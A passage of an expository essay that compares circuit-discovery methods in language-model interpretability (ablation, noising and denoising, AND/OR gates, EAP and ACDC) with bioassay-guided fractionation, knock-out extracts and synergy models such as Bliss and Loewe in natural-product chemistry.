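If the slope is 0.5 and the replacement would lower the value by 2, the score should fall by about 1. A single backward pass, the calculation developers use in training, gives the slopes for all the connections, so EAP needs only that pass and two ordinary runs. The estimate fails when the slope is nearly flat at the original value but steep further along. A variant, EAP-IG, addresses this by averaging the slope over several points between the altered input and the original.

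EAP-IG has largely replaced ACDC as the standard choice. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, offers both and recommends EAP-IG as the default. Another group of methods attaches an adjustable gate to every connection and trains the gates to close as many connections as possible while preserving the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues found that these methods and the slope-based ones located circuits best. According to Barez and colleagues, trained gates usually give smaller circuits, but the circuits can vary with random factors and training settings. In a later competition built on the benchmark Mueller and colleagues used, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

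EAP is faster, but it calculates each slope with the rest of the network intact, so its scores may miss joint effects, which appear only when several connections change together. ACDC at least tests each connection after removing others. Researchers still use ACDC, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) ran it alongside EAP-IG and a method with trained gates.

### One or two neurons behind a verdict

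Ahmad and colleagues came closer to finding a single active part. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, and kept only the pairs that the model classified correctly. The score was the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, summed over the two statements.

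Researchers had noticed a few neurons whose activity differed sharply between true and false statements. To test these neurons, they ran the model on one statement from a true-false pair and set each neuron to the value it took on the other.

| Model | Neurons swapped | Intact score | Score after the swap | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
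| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

This is a high concentration, given that each model has several hundred thousand neurons. In the peppertree search, the final compound accounted for about 11% of the extract's activity.

Swapping a neuron makes it signal the wrong verdict instead of just silencing it, so the score can drop by more than 100%. Swapping every component would turn the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and the Llama model's score would fall from 7.78 to −7.78, a drop of 200%. On Mueller and colleagues' scale, which runs from the intact model to one with everything replaced, the neurons therefore account for half the stated figures, or 26% to 28%.

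Either way, much of the verdict comes from other parts of the network. The average score stayed positive in all four models, so the rest of the network still pushed towards the right verdict while these neurons pushed towards the wrong one. Many other units may each contribute a little, as several compounds probably did in the peppertree extract. Ahmad and colleagues looked for candidates among units whose outputs directly raise or lower words such as "true" and "false", so they could have missed units that act less directly. Part of the remainder comes from units that oppose the main neurons in the intact model and oppose them less after the swap. This makes the drop in score smaller, so the drop may understate the main neurons' effect.

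The result also does not show where the model computes whether a statement is true. The Llama neuron can signal that a statement is true only because earlier components have processed the statement and supplied the relevant information. Ahmad and colleagues ran a removal test, but a neuron isolated from those components would have nothing to signal.

Circuits normally leave part of a behaviour unexplained. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, even when it contains many components.

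### Where a network is unlike an extract

The Llama neuron depends on earlier components in a way that has no close parallel in most extracts. Compounds in a flask can react with one another, but removing one usually doesn't change the amounts of the others. In a network, the measured effect of ablating a head combines the head's own contribution with the responses of everything downstream, which is why Wang and colleagues needed path patching.

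A researcher also has to choose which units to divide a network into, whereas molecules have definite structures, so two laboratories that isolate taxol have isolated the same thing. The units can be layers, heads, neurons or connections, and the same head can be counted separately at each position in the text. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes 26 heads, which is 18% of the model's heads, but it uses only 1.1% of the combinations of head and position. Some researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express a model's activity in units that they hope are more meaningful. When Mueller and colleagues tested how well different units matched particular concepts, the autoencoder's units did no better than ordinary neurons.

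One neuron can also serve several functions. A pure compound can have several effects too, but the chemist knows they all come from one structure. A neuron that matters for two behaviours may belong to a single mechanism that both use, or to two unrelated mechanisms. However finely the researcher divides the network, there may be no components that are pure in the chemist's sense.

The last difference makes the search easier on a network. Each assay uses up some of the chemist's material, but a researcher can run the same model on the same prompt any number of times and get practically the same numbers.

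A search can give different results even when the network's runs are repeatable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five small models, all for the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the tokens were and ran three searches for each condition. The circuits differed even between searches under the same condition, but they did the same job. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most conditions shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the algorithm picks one of many interchangeable circuits. A researcher who ran it only once would not know that the others existed.

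## Testing a part alone and removing it find different things

Fractionation mainly tests parts alone, while ablation removes a part and tests what remains, so the simple form of the analogy compares two different experiments. They can give opposite results for the same part, depending on how the parts combine.

### Three ways for two parts to combine

Suppose an effect depends only on two parts, A and B. The table shows how much of the effect each combination produces in three simple cases.

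| Parts present | Both needed (AND) | Either enough (OR) | Contributions add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A only | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| B only | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each test of A compares two rows of this table:

isolation result for A = effect with A only − effect with neither

removal result for A = effect with both − effect with B only

Both formulas measure the difference that A makes. The isolation test measures it with B absent and the removal test with B present, so the results match only if A's effect doesn't depend on whether B is present.

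| Test | AND | OR | Contributions add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A 0%, B 0% | A 100%, B 100% | A 40%, B 60% |
| Removal | A 100%, B 100% | A 0%, B 0% | A 40%, B 60% |

Testing each part alone finds nothing when the behaviour needs both parts (AND). The same thing happens in chemistry when a column separates two compounds that work only together into different fractions. If either part is enough (OR), removing one at a time finds nothing because the other still produces the behaviour, just as a person who closes one eye still sees colour with the other.

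Ablation is therefore better for finding parts that work only together, as long as nothing else in the network can replace them. Its measurements are correct, but it is a mistake to treat them as shares of the effect. Under AND, removing either part destroys the whole effect, so each part scores 100% and the two results add up to 200%. Ten parts that were all necessary would add up to 1,000%. Similarly, if ablating one head removes 60% of a behaviour, the results from ablating each of the other heads may still add up to far more than 40%.

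One remedy is to divide the joint effect equally among the parts. Chen and colleagues do this when they compare connections in a network. If two connections form an AND and their joint effect is 0.8, each gets 0.4. The shares then add up to the joint effect, but the researcher has to know first which parts act together.

### An antibiotic and a blocked pump

A well-known natural example comes close to AND. Berberine is an antibacterial compound in barberry, goldenseal and several other medicinal plants. *Staphylococcus aureus*, the bacterium in the pineapple sage study, pumps berberine out of its cells with a protein called NorA. Another plant compound, 5'-methoxyhydnocarpin, does not stop the bacterium by itself but blocks NorA, so berberine builds up inside the cells, as González-Lamothe, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) explain in *Plant Antimicrobial Agents and Their Effects on Plant and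 Human Pathogens*.

A chemist who tested 5'-methoxyhydnocarpin alone would discard it as inactive, but *Berberine and its nanoformulations and extracts* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it lowers berberine's MIC eightfold. Piperine, from black pepper, helps berberine in a similar way (*Interaction Metabolomics to Discover Synergists in Natural Product Mixtures*).

Berberine alone stops the bacterium at a high enough dose, so the case is not a strict AND. Chemists call it potentiation when a compound with no effect of its own makes another one stronger. Yang and colleagues list published MICs of berberine for *S. aureus* that mostly fall between 12 and 512 micrograms per millilitre, with 256 for several laboratory strains. An eightfold reduction would lower an MIC of 256 to 32, and the effect a chemist sees would then depend on the dose of berberine.

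| Berberine (micrograms per millilitre) | Berberine alone | 5'-methoxyhydnocarpin alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Growth | Growth | Growth |
| 128 | Growth | Growth | No growth |
| 256 | No growth | Growth | No growth |

Only the row for 128 looks like AND. At 256, the pump blocker seems to contribute nothing, even in a removal test. A chemist who tested fractions at that dose would correctly identify berberine as an antibiotic, but might never learn that the plant also makes a compound that multiplies berberine's potency by eight.

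A yes-or-no assay can produce an AND pattern from two compounds that do not interact. Suppose two antibiotics work in the same way, so that their doses simply add, and an extract supplies each at 60% of its own minimum inhibitory concentration. Neither stops growth alone, but the two together do, because their percentages add up to 120%. If the chemist doubles the dose, each compound reaches 120% by itself, so either one is enough to stop growth and the pattern changes to OR.

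Chemists reduce this problem by testing many concentrations. Researchers studying a network can take a similar precaution by using a graded score, such as the difference between two logits, instead of accuracy. An AND pattern alone therefore does not establish synergy. Establishing it also requires comparing the parts' combined effect with the effect they would have together if they did not interact.

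### Removing one compound from an extract

Chemists can also run removal tests. They take one compound out of an extract and run the bioassay on what remains, called a knock-out extract.

*Immunological Separation of Bioactive Natural Compounds from Crude Drug Extract* (Uto, Ohta and colleagues, 2021) describes how the group removed glycyrrhizin, the most abundant active compound in licorice root, from a licorice extract. They packed a column with a gel carrying antibodies that bind glycyrrhizin and very little else, then circulated the extract through it overnight. The glycyrrhizin stuck to the antibodies while the other compounds passed through. The column captured 99.55% of the 1,275 micrograms of glycyrrhizin in the sample and let 0.27% through. Three other licorice compounds they checked remained in the same pattern as before.

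They then tested the extracts on mouse immune cells. A bacterial toxin makes these cells produce nitric oxide, which is involved in inflammation, and licorice extract reduces how much they produce. Tanaka, Morinaga and colleagues (2012), in *Application of Monoclonal Antibodies against Bioactive Natural Products*, give the doses, which match the proportions in the original extract.

| Treatment (micrograms per millilitre) | Reduction in nitric oxide |
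|---|---|
| Whole extract (100) | 57.7% |
| Glycyrrhizin alone | Not significant |
| Knock-out extract (89.4) | 17.8% |
| Knock-out extract (89.4) with glycyrrhizin put back (10.6) | 33.5% |

Bioassay-guided fractionation would have discarded glycyrrhizin, because glycyrrhizin alone has no measurable effect, yet removing it has a large effect. By the formulas of Barez and colleagues, its sufficiency is close to zero and its necessity is 1 − 17.8/57.7, or about 0.69.

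The last row of the table suggests that 0.69 is too high. If the column had removed only glycyrrhizin, putting the same amount back should have restored the full 57.7%. Instead, the figure rose from 17.8% to 33.5%, about two-fifths of the loss. The column may have held back or altered some other compound, or the assay may vary a good deal from run to run. Uto and colleagues interpret the result as synergy, and the increase supports this, since glycyrrhizin had no significant effect alone. But that increase of about 16 percentage points is a better estimate of what glycyrrhizin adds than the 40-point drop after its removal.

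This gives chemists a good reason to follow a removal test with a recombination test, but ablation hardly needs one because it is exactly reversible.

Glycyrrhizin's role also depends on the bioassay. When the group exposed kidney cells to high glucose, the cells began to change in a way that contributes to scarring in diabetic kidney disease. The knock-out extract prevented this as well as the whole extract did, and glycyrrhizin alone had little effect, so both tests suggest that glycyrrhizin does not matter in this bioassay.

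The same approach works on units larger than single compounds. *Application of Monoclonal Antibodies against Naturally Occurring Bioactive Ingredients* (Fujii, Uto and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of Kamiuntanto, a Japanese medicine made from thirteen herbs. It raises the activity of an enzyme that makes a chemical messenger in the brain. The effect disappeared when the experimenters left out the root of *Polygala tenuifolia*. Fujii and colleagues conclude that this is an active herb, but the removal test shows only that the effect depends on the root, which might do nothing without the other twelve herbs.

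They also describe an extract of the shrub *Ephedra* that relieved pain and inflammation even without ephedrine, the shrub's best-known active compound. Since they count pain relief among ephedrine's own effects, this looks like redundancy, with other compounds able to relieve pain when ephedrine is absent.

In hops, isolation and removal point to the same compound. *Identification of a potent phytoestrogen in hops (Humulus lupulus L.) and beer* (1999) used bioassay-guided fractionation to trace the oestrogen-like activity of hops to 8-prenylnaringenin. Chemists later used countercurrent separation to remove this compound and three related ones from a hop extract (*K‑Targeted Metabolomic Analysis Extends Chemical Subtraction to DESIGNER Extracts*). Dietz, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested extracts containing different amounts of these compounds and found that the oestrogen-like activity depended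 on the level of 8-prenylnaringenin (*DESIGNER Extracts as Tools to Balance Estrogenic and Chemopreventive Activities of Botanicals*).

They also found that large amounts of another hop compound, xanthohumol, weakened this activity. Testing xanthohumol alone for oestrogen-like activity could not have revealed that, because there would have been no activity for it to weaken. Two heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit similarly made the right answer less likely. Researchers can find such heads by ablating them and seeing the score rise.

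In *The DESIGNER Approach Helps Decipher the Hypoglycemic Bioactive Principles of Artemisia dracunculus*, Yu, Simmler and colleagues (2019) made a knock-out extract by removing two compounds with the same formula and nearly the same structure from an antidiabetic extract of Russian tarragon. Their experiments confirmed that the more abundant compound is a major cause of the extract's effect on insulin signalling in muscle, but that compound did not explain all of the extract's biological activity. Removing both was a sensible precaution, because if either could produce the effect alone, removing only one might have changed nothing. However, removing them together does not show how much each contributes.

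Chemists use removal tests far less freely than interpretability researchers do. Removing a compound with an antibody column requires an antibody that binds it, and according to Fujii and colleagues, fewer than 50 natural active compounds have a suitable one. Countercurrent separation doesn't need an antibody, but the chemist has to know how the compound divides between two liquids. Because both methods require choosing a compound in advance, a knock-out extract is mostly a way to test a compound the chemist already suspects, whereas a researcher can ablate every head in a model without any idea which one matters.

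### Corrupting a working run and restoring a corrupted one

Interpretability researchers can also run both tests. They need a pair of texts, one that calls for the behaviour and an altered one that does not. Chen and colleagues alter Wang and colleagues' sentence about Mary and John so that Alice gives the drink. No name is then repeated, so "Mary" is no longer the only natural answer.

The removal test is ordinary ablation on the original sentence, with replacement values from the altered one. Researchers call this noising.

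Denoising is close to an isolation test. The researcher runs the model on the altered sentence but replaces one component's output with its value from the original sentence. If the model's preference for "Mary" returns, that one value was enough to restore it.

Denoising isolates a component only partly. The rest of the network still processes an English sentence about people in a shop, and later components respond to the restored value. The component is alone only in carrying the information that distinguishes the two sentences. A closer chemical parallel would be adding a pure compound to an inactive extract rather than to a plain culture of bacteria.

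A stored value also has an advantage. It already includes the earlier components' results, so the researcher can test whether the signal is enough without keeping everything that produced it.

Chen and colleagues built a tiny transformer to compare the two tests. It adds the outputs of its two attention heads and applies a simple function to the sum. The function uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

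- **AND:** output = ReLU(sum − 1)
- **OR:** output = 1 − ReLU(1 − sum)
- **Contributions add:** output = ReLU(sum)

In the AND and OR versions, each head contributes 1 to the sum. The AND version outputs 1 when both heads work and the sum is 2, but 0 when only one works and the sum is 1. The OR version outputs 1 in both cases, and 0 only when neither head works. In the additive version, the heads contribute 1 and 1.5, or 40% and 60% of the total. Any joint action comes from the function applied to the sum.

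Chen and colleagues call these arrangements gates, and derive a general rule for which test recovers which gate.

| Test | AND | OR | Contributions add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | All parts | One part or none | All parts |
| Denoising | One part or none | All parts | All parts |

The search method determines whether one part is recovered or none. ACDC, the greedy algorithm, recovers one because it leaves earlier changes in place. Suppose it uses denoising on an AND gate. Restoring A changes nothing, so the algorithm marks A as unimportant and leaves it restored. Restoring B then brings the behaviour back, because A is already working, and the algorithm keeps only B. If it had started with B, it would have kept only A.

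EAP, the faster method based on slopes, recovers none. In the OR version of the tiny network, the sum is 2 when both heads work, and the output stays at 1 until the sum drops below 1. The slope at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates that neither head has any effect. In the AND version under denoising, the sum starts at 0, where the slope is also zero, so EAP misses both heads.

Most circuit searches use only noising, according to Chen and colleagues. They therefore tend to miss backup parts, while fractionation tends to miss partners.

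### What a faithful circuit and a complete circuit contain

Researchers can apply the same two tests to a whole circuit. They measure faithfulness with an isolation test, ablating everything outside the circuit. Completeness is whether the circuit includes everything that matters, which Wang and colleagues examined with their test for missing parts. There are too many sets of heads to try them all, so Chen and colleagues use a removal test, which is simpler. They remove the entire circuit from the network and see whether the behaviour collapses.

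They then work out the smallest circuit that would do as well as possible on each measure.

- **Faithful:** every part of each AND gate, every part whose contribution adds, and any one part of each OR gate.
- **Complete:** every part of each OR gate, every part whose contribution adds, and any one part of each AND gate.

In a hypothetical example, four heads produce a behaviour. Heads A and B form an AND gate that supplies half of the score, and C and D form an OR gate that supplies the other half.

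| Circuit | Score with only the circuit | Score with the circuit removed |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100% | 50% |
| A, C and D | 50% | 0% |
| A, B, C and D | 100% | 0% |

The circuit of A, B and C has perfect faithfulness, but when the researcher removes it from the network, D takes over from C and half of the behaviour survives. Removing A, C and D eliminates the behaviour, but those three heads alone produce only half of it, because A has no effect without B.

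A search based on removal tests tends to produce a circuit that passes an isolation test, provided it keeps at least one part of each OR gate. An isolated circuit needs every part of an AND gate, and noising finds those parts. The circuit can work without the backups that noising misses. Because it can omit those backups, a highly faithful circuit may be the wrong list of parts to disable when trying to switch a behaviour off.

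Chen and colleagues propose running both noising and denoising and comparing the two resulting circuits. They classify connections found only by noising as parts of AND gates, those found only by denoising as parts of OR gates, and those found by both as additive. The two circuits should be about the same size, or the comparison will misclassify additive connections as parts of AND or OR gates.

The AND, OR and additive labels were checked on GPT-2 Small with the repeated-name task, by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little, and for additive connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The labels also fit what the heads do. AND gates mostly joined heads with different jobs. For example, some of the heads that detect the repeated name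 needed input from two different kinds of earlier head. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same job.

The combined search gave more complete circuits on all three tasks that Chen and colleagues tried. Removing a circuit found with both tests hurt the model's performance more than removing an equally large one found by noising alone. The circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random settings and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the repeated-name task, adding denoising reduced the average disagreement by about 22 connections for ACDC and about 90 for EdgePruning, which trains a switch on every connection. OR gates may therefore partly explain why Bayat Makou and colleagues got different circuits from repeated searches for the same behaviour.

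As the theory predicts, faithfulness barely changed when Chen and colleagues added denoising to ACDC or EdgePruning. They describe the benefit of the combined search as mainly theoretical for now, and a researcher who judges circuits only by faithfulness has little reason to prefer it.

Their rules also assume that each gate leads directly to the output. When one gate feeds into another, even both tests together can miss parts. Suppose a behaviour appears if A and B are both working, or if C is working. Removing any one of the three changes nothing, because either C or the pair is still intact. Tested alone, C produces the behaviour, but neither A nor B does. A researcher who tested each part singly in both ways would find C and conclude that A and B were irrelevant. To discover their role, the researcher would have to disable C before removing A or B, or test A and B as a pair.

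## Measuring whether two parts act jointly

In a yes-or-no assay, two antibiotics whose doses merely add can look as if each needs the other. To claim synergy, a chemist therefore has to state what the two compounds would do together if they did not interact, and then show that they do more. *Network Pharmacology of Natural Products from Computational Prediction to Experimental Validation* requires this for any claim of synergy, and requires the chemist to choose the no-interaction model beforehand. Finding that two compounds act on the same pathway is a reason to look for synergy, but not evidence of it.

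Adding the two effects is too simple, because two drugs that each kill 60% of the cells cannot kill 120% together, as *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* points out. Most chemists use one of two other models, which *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) compares in detail.

### Two models of no interaction

Bliss independence combines effects in the way that independent chances combine. If drug 1 kills a fraction y₁ of the cells, drug 2 can act only on the cells that are still alive, and it kills a fraction y₂ of those:

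expected effect = y₁ + (1 − y₁) × y₂ = y₁ + y₂ − y₁y₂

For two drugs that each kill 60% of the cells, this gives 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36, or 84%. The surviving fractions multiply, so 40% of 40%, or 16%, of the cells are left.

Loewe additivity is about doses. Suppose 10 units of drug 1 halve growth, and so do 40 units of drug 2. If the drugs do not interact, a chemist can swap each unit of drug 1 for four units of drug 2 and get the same result, so 5 units of drug 1 with 20 of drug 2 should also halve growth. For any chosen effect, the rule is

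(dose of drug 1 in the mixture ÷ dose of drug 1 needed alone) + (dose of drug 2 in the mixture ÷ dose of drug 2 needed alone) = 1

Here 5/10 + 20/40 = 1. If the mixture reaches the effect with smaller doses, the sum is below 1 and the drugs show Loewe synergy. If it needs larger doses, they show Loewe antagonism.

The main argument for Loewe additivity is the sham experiment, in which somebody combines a drug with itself. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* describes it as an accident in which the experimenter means to add a second drug but adds another dose of the first. Five units plus five more are ten units of the same drug, so there should be no interaction under a sound model. Loewe additivity always passes this test, while Bliss independence often fails it.

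A common rule of thumb is to use Loewe additivity for drugs that act on the same target and Bliss independence for drugs that act on separate ones. Tang and colleagues doubt that this rule is reliable, because there is little evidence that real drugs combine as their mechanisms would suggest. They treat both models as ways to pick out combinations that deserve further study.

### Isoboles and the fractional inhibitory concentration

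Chemists often test Loewe additivity on a graph. Each axis shows the dose of one drug, and each point is a mixture that just reaches a fixed effect, such as halving growth. The line through these points is called an isobole. If the drugs don't interact, it is a straight line between the doses at which each drug alone reaches the effect. Synergy bends it towards the origin, because the mixtures reach the effect at lower doses than additivity predicts, and antagonism bends it outwards.

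The data usually come from a checkerboard assay. The experimenter dilutes one drug along the rows of a plate and the other down the columns, so every well contains a different pair of doses.

The fractional inhibitory concentration (FIC) sum turns one point on the isobole into a number:

FIC sum = (MIC of A with B present ÷ MIC of A alone) + (MIC of B with A present ÷ MIC of B alone)

This is the left-hand side of Loewe's rule, with the minimum inhibitory concentration as the chosen effect. An IC50 works equally well. Under the earliest interpretation, any sum below 1 meant synergy, but Caesar and Cech recommend stricter cut-offs.

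| FIC sum | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Synergy |
| Above 0.5, up to 1 | Additivity |
| Above 1, up to 4 | Indifference (no interaction) |
| Above 4 | Antagonism |

The cut-offs guard against false claims caused by measurement error. An MIC from a twofold dilution series can easily be one step too high or too low, so a drug combined with itself, whose true sum is 1, could come out at 0.5 or 2. But the cut-offs also depart from Loewe additivity, since a sum of 3 counts as indifference even though the mixture needed three times the predicted dose.

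An FIC sum also describes only one level of effect, though two drugs can interact at some doses and not others. Caesar and Cech describe newer scores that use the whole grid of doses, but as of 2019 chemists had not applied them to complex natural mixtures.

### Berberine and piperine

Piperine blocks the pump that *Staphylococcus aureus* uses to expel berberine. *Interaction Metabolomics to Discover Synergists in Natural Product Mixtures* reports a checkerboard assay in which berberine alone had an MIC of 150 micrograms per millilitre. Adding 50 micrograms per millilitre of piperine lowered the MIC to 9.38, one sixteenth of that. The reported FIC sum is 0.19, well inside the range for synergy.

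That sum appears to depend on an assumed MIC for piperine. Berberine's share is 9.38/150, or about 0.06, which leaves about 0.13 for piperine. That share implies that piperine alone has an MIC of roughly 400, but piperine alone had no measurable activity, and the checkerboard went no higher than 50. If piperine cannot stop growth at any dose, its share is zero and the sum is 0.06. If its MIC were 100, one dilution above the highest dose in the checkerboard, the sum would be 0.56 and would miss the cut-off. Caesar and Cech note that Loewe additivity becomes inconsistent when one compound can reach an effect that the other cannot.

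The sixteenfold drop in berberine's MIC does not depend on any such assumption, and a second experiment supports it. The experimenters separated a mixture of 21 inactive natural compounds into fractions, added known amounts of berberine and piperine, and measured how much each sample inhibited growth.

| Added to the fraction (micrograms per millilitre) | Inhibition |
|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4% |
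| Berberine (32) | 15.8% |
| Piperine (32) | 8.7% |
| Berberine (32) and piperine (32) | 99.1% |

Bliss independence predicts inhibition of 0.158 + 0.087 − 0.158 × 0.087, or about 23%, for the pair. This is too high because it counts the background inhibition of 7.4% twice; counting it once gives about 17%. Under Loewe additivity, an inert compound adds nothing, so the prediction is berberine's 15.8%. The measured inhibition of 99.1% is synergy under either model.

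The result depended heavily on dose. Inhibition was 64% with 24 micrograms per millilitre of each compound, 31% with 16 of each, and 5% with 8 of each. The 5% was no more than the background, so a chemist who tested only the lowest dose would have found no interaction.

### Why the models can disagree

Berberine and piperine count as synergistic under both models because the effect is so large. When the effect is smaller, the result can depend on the shape of the drugs' dose-response curves. The same experimenters also tested berberine alone at several doses, and their figures are enough to run a sham experiment on paper.

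| Berberine dose | Inhibition from one dose | Bliss prediction for two doses | Measured inhibition at double the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14% | 26% | 20% |
| 32 | 20% | 37% | 88% |
| 50 | 29% | 50% | 98% |

By Bliss independence, berberine is strongly synergistic with itself at 32 and 50 micrograms per millilitre and slightly antagonistic at 16. Loewe additivity predicts the measured values in the last column by definition. The Bliss prediction fails because berberine's dose-response curve is steep, with inhibition rising from 29% at 50 micrograms per millilitre to 88% at 64.

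Tang and colleagues report that Loewe additivity generally predicts a larger combined effect than Bliss independence when the dose-response curves are very steep, and a smaller one when they are flatter. *Bliss and Loewe interaction analyses of clinically relevant drug combinations* explains that the two predictions coincide when the curves are exponential, so that each extra unit of a drug kills the same proportion of the remaining cells.

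Methods for scoring synergy often disagree in practice. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* compares four of them on 391,652 dose grids from a public database. Bliss and Loewe scores correlated at only 0.33. Depending on the two methods compared, 21% to 34% of the grids showed synergy by one and antagonism by the other. In *Optimal Effective Concentration Combinations and synergy evaluations for binary antimicrobial combinations*, which tested three antiseptics and an antibiotic, the Bliss scores were generally the more favourable to synergy.

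Some data sets give much closer agreement. *Artificial intelligence-driven identification and mechanistic exploration of synergistic anti-aging compounds* reports a correlation of 0.95 between Bliss scores and a score resembling Loewe's for combinations of compounds from a herbal formula. The lists of the 50 most synergistic combinations under each score overlapped by 98%.

At a conference in Saariselkä, Finland, in 1992, researchers agreed on a compromise that anyone may use either model but should name it, by writing "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe synergy". Tang and colleagues think this left the choice to habit, and observe that researchers tend to favour whichever model predicts the smaller effect, because a smaller prediction makes synergy easier to find. They propose the term "strong synergy" for a combination whose effect exceeds both predictions and "weak synergy" for one whose effect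 exceeds only one.

Caesar and Cech object that the proposal treats the models as equally valid. The evidence is mixed. Loewe models were better in one comparison at separating synergy from other effects, but Bliss models were more consistent for combinations of more than two drugs. The proposal also fails the sham experiment, in which a compound is combined with itself. Berberine combined with itself at 32 micrograms per millilitre exceeds the Bliss prediction and exactly matches the Loewe prediction, so under the proposal it falls on the border between weak and strong synergy.

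### One pair of compounds, several interactions

Even after a model is chosen, two compounds do not have a single, fixed interaction. Sweet wormwood, *Artemisia annua*, is the source of the malaria drug artemisinin. Suberu, Gorka and colleagues (2013), in *Anti-Plasmodial Polyvalent Interactions in Artemisia annua L. Aqueous Extract*, found that tea made from the plant was three to seven times as potent as its artemisinin content would suggest. They then tested mixtures of artemisinin and other compounds from the plant on two strains of the malaria parasite, one sensitive to the older drug chloroquine and one resistant to it.

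| Compound combined with artemisinin | Ratio (artemisinin to compound) | FIC sum, sensitive strain | FIC sum, resistant strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-Caffeoylquinic acid | 1:3 | 1.17 | 2.09 |
| 3-Caffeoylquinic acid | 1:10 | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| 3-Caffeoylquinic acid | 1:100 | 0.78 | 1.18 |
| Rosmarinic acid | 1:3 | 0.89 | 4.95 |
| Arteannuin B | 1:3 | 1.25 | 0.34 |

Suberu and colleagues counted any sum below 0.9 as synergy and any above 1.5 as antagonism. By these cutoffs, 3-caffeoylquinic acid changed from additive to synergistic against the sensitive strain when its share of the mixture rose. Rosmarinic acid was synergistic against one strain and antagonistic against the other.

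The stricter cut-offs leave much less synergy. Of the 34 sums in the full results, only the 0.34 for arteannuin B against the resistant strain is below 0.5. But the strains still differ, with rosmarinic acid going from additivity to antagonism and arteannuin B from indifference to synergy.

The explanations are tentative. Suberu and colleagues suggest that arteannuin B interferes with the parasite's defence against chloroquine. Artemisinin is thought to kill parasites by producing highly reactive molecules, which 3-caffeoylquinic acid may neutralise at low doses but add to at high ones.

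These interactions do not explain the tea's potency, because the mixtures contained the compounds in very different proportions from the tea. The ratios in the table are ratios of stock solution volumes, and the experimenters made each stock in proportion to the compound's own IC50. Against the sensitive strain, artemisinin is about 3,000 times as potent as 3-caffeoylquinic acid, so a 1:3 mixture had roughly 9,000 molecules of the acid for every molecule of artemisinin. The tea contained similar weights of the two. It also contained only 1.3 milligrams of arteannuin B per litre, compared with 47.5 of artemisinin.

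A later review, *Phytochemical synergy in artemisia annua herbal tea against malaria*, nevertheless describes flavonoids and other compounds in the plant as synergistic with artemisinin, and cites these experiments in support. The two flavonoids that Suberu and colleagues tested, casticin and isovitexin, were antagonistic in both strains by the team's own cut-offs. Earlier studies did find synergy with casticin, but at higher ratios.

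The FIC sum also depends on the bioassay. Caesar and Cech describe a study in which the same combination of two Chinese herbs, Danshen and Gegen, had an FIC sum of 0.75 in a test of inflammation, 1.03 in a test of fat-laden cells and 2.02 in a test of muscle-cell growth.

### The interaction term for two components

A researcher can measure the joint action of two network components, A and B, with four behaviour scores. The rest of the network stays intact throughout, and "A only" means the researcher has ablated B but not A.

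interaction term = score with both − score with A only − score with B only + score with neither

A positive term means that the two components together add more to the score than the sum of what each adds alone, which is synergy. A term of zero means that their contributions are additive. If both components are necessary (AND), the term is 100 − 0 − 0 + 0, or 100 percentage points. If either is enough (OR), the term is negative: 100 − 100 − 100 + 0, or −100 percentage points. For berberine and piperine, it is 99.1 − 15.8 − 8.7 + 7.4, or 82 percentage points.

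Rearranging the formula shows how the term relates to the isolation and removal tests:

interaction term = (both − B only) − (A only − neither) = removal result for A − isolation result for A

The gap between the two tests therefore measures joint action. In the licorice experiment, glycyrrhizin added about 16 percentage points to the effect of the knock-out extract but had no significant effect alone, so its interaction term with the rest of the extract is about 16 points.

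In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove the same relation for a component and everything in the network that bypasses it. Noising, the usual ablation that substitutes values from an altered prompt, gives the denoising result plus the interaction term. An ordinary ablation result therefore includes the component's interaction with the rest of the network.

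Caesar and Cech say that testing two samples alone and together at one dose can suggest synergy but cannot establish it, so chemists would want more than four measurements. Interpretability researchers usually test only the equivalent of one dose, because they either leave a component intact or ablate it. They could adapt the checkerboard assay by scaling two components' outputs to three-quarters, a half and a quarter of their normal values and drawing an isobole. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did something similar with one component at a time, moving a head's output gradually from its original value to its value on an altered prompt. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

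Prompts can change an interaction in a network, much as the dose ratio and the parasite strain did for artemisinin. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by noising and again by denoising, on a task in which the model has to name the person who receives a drink. The two rankings would be identical if there were no interaction. Their correlation was 0.92 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. The second alteration changed the components' outputs more, so they could interact more. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding interactions between parts of a text, similarly calculates them separately for each input.

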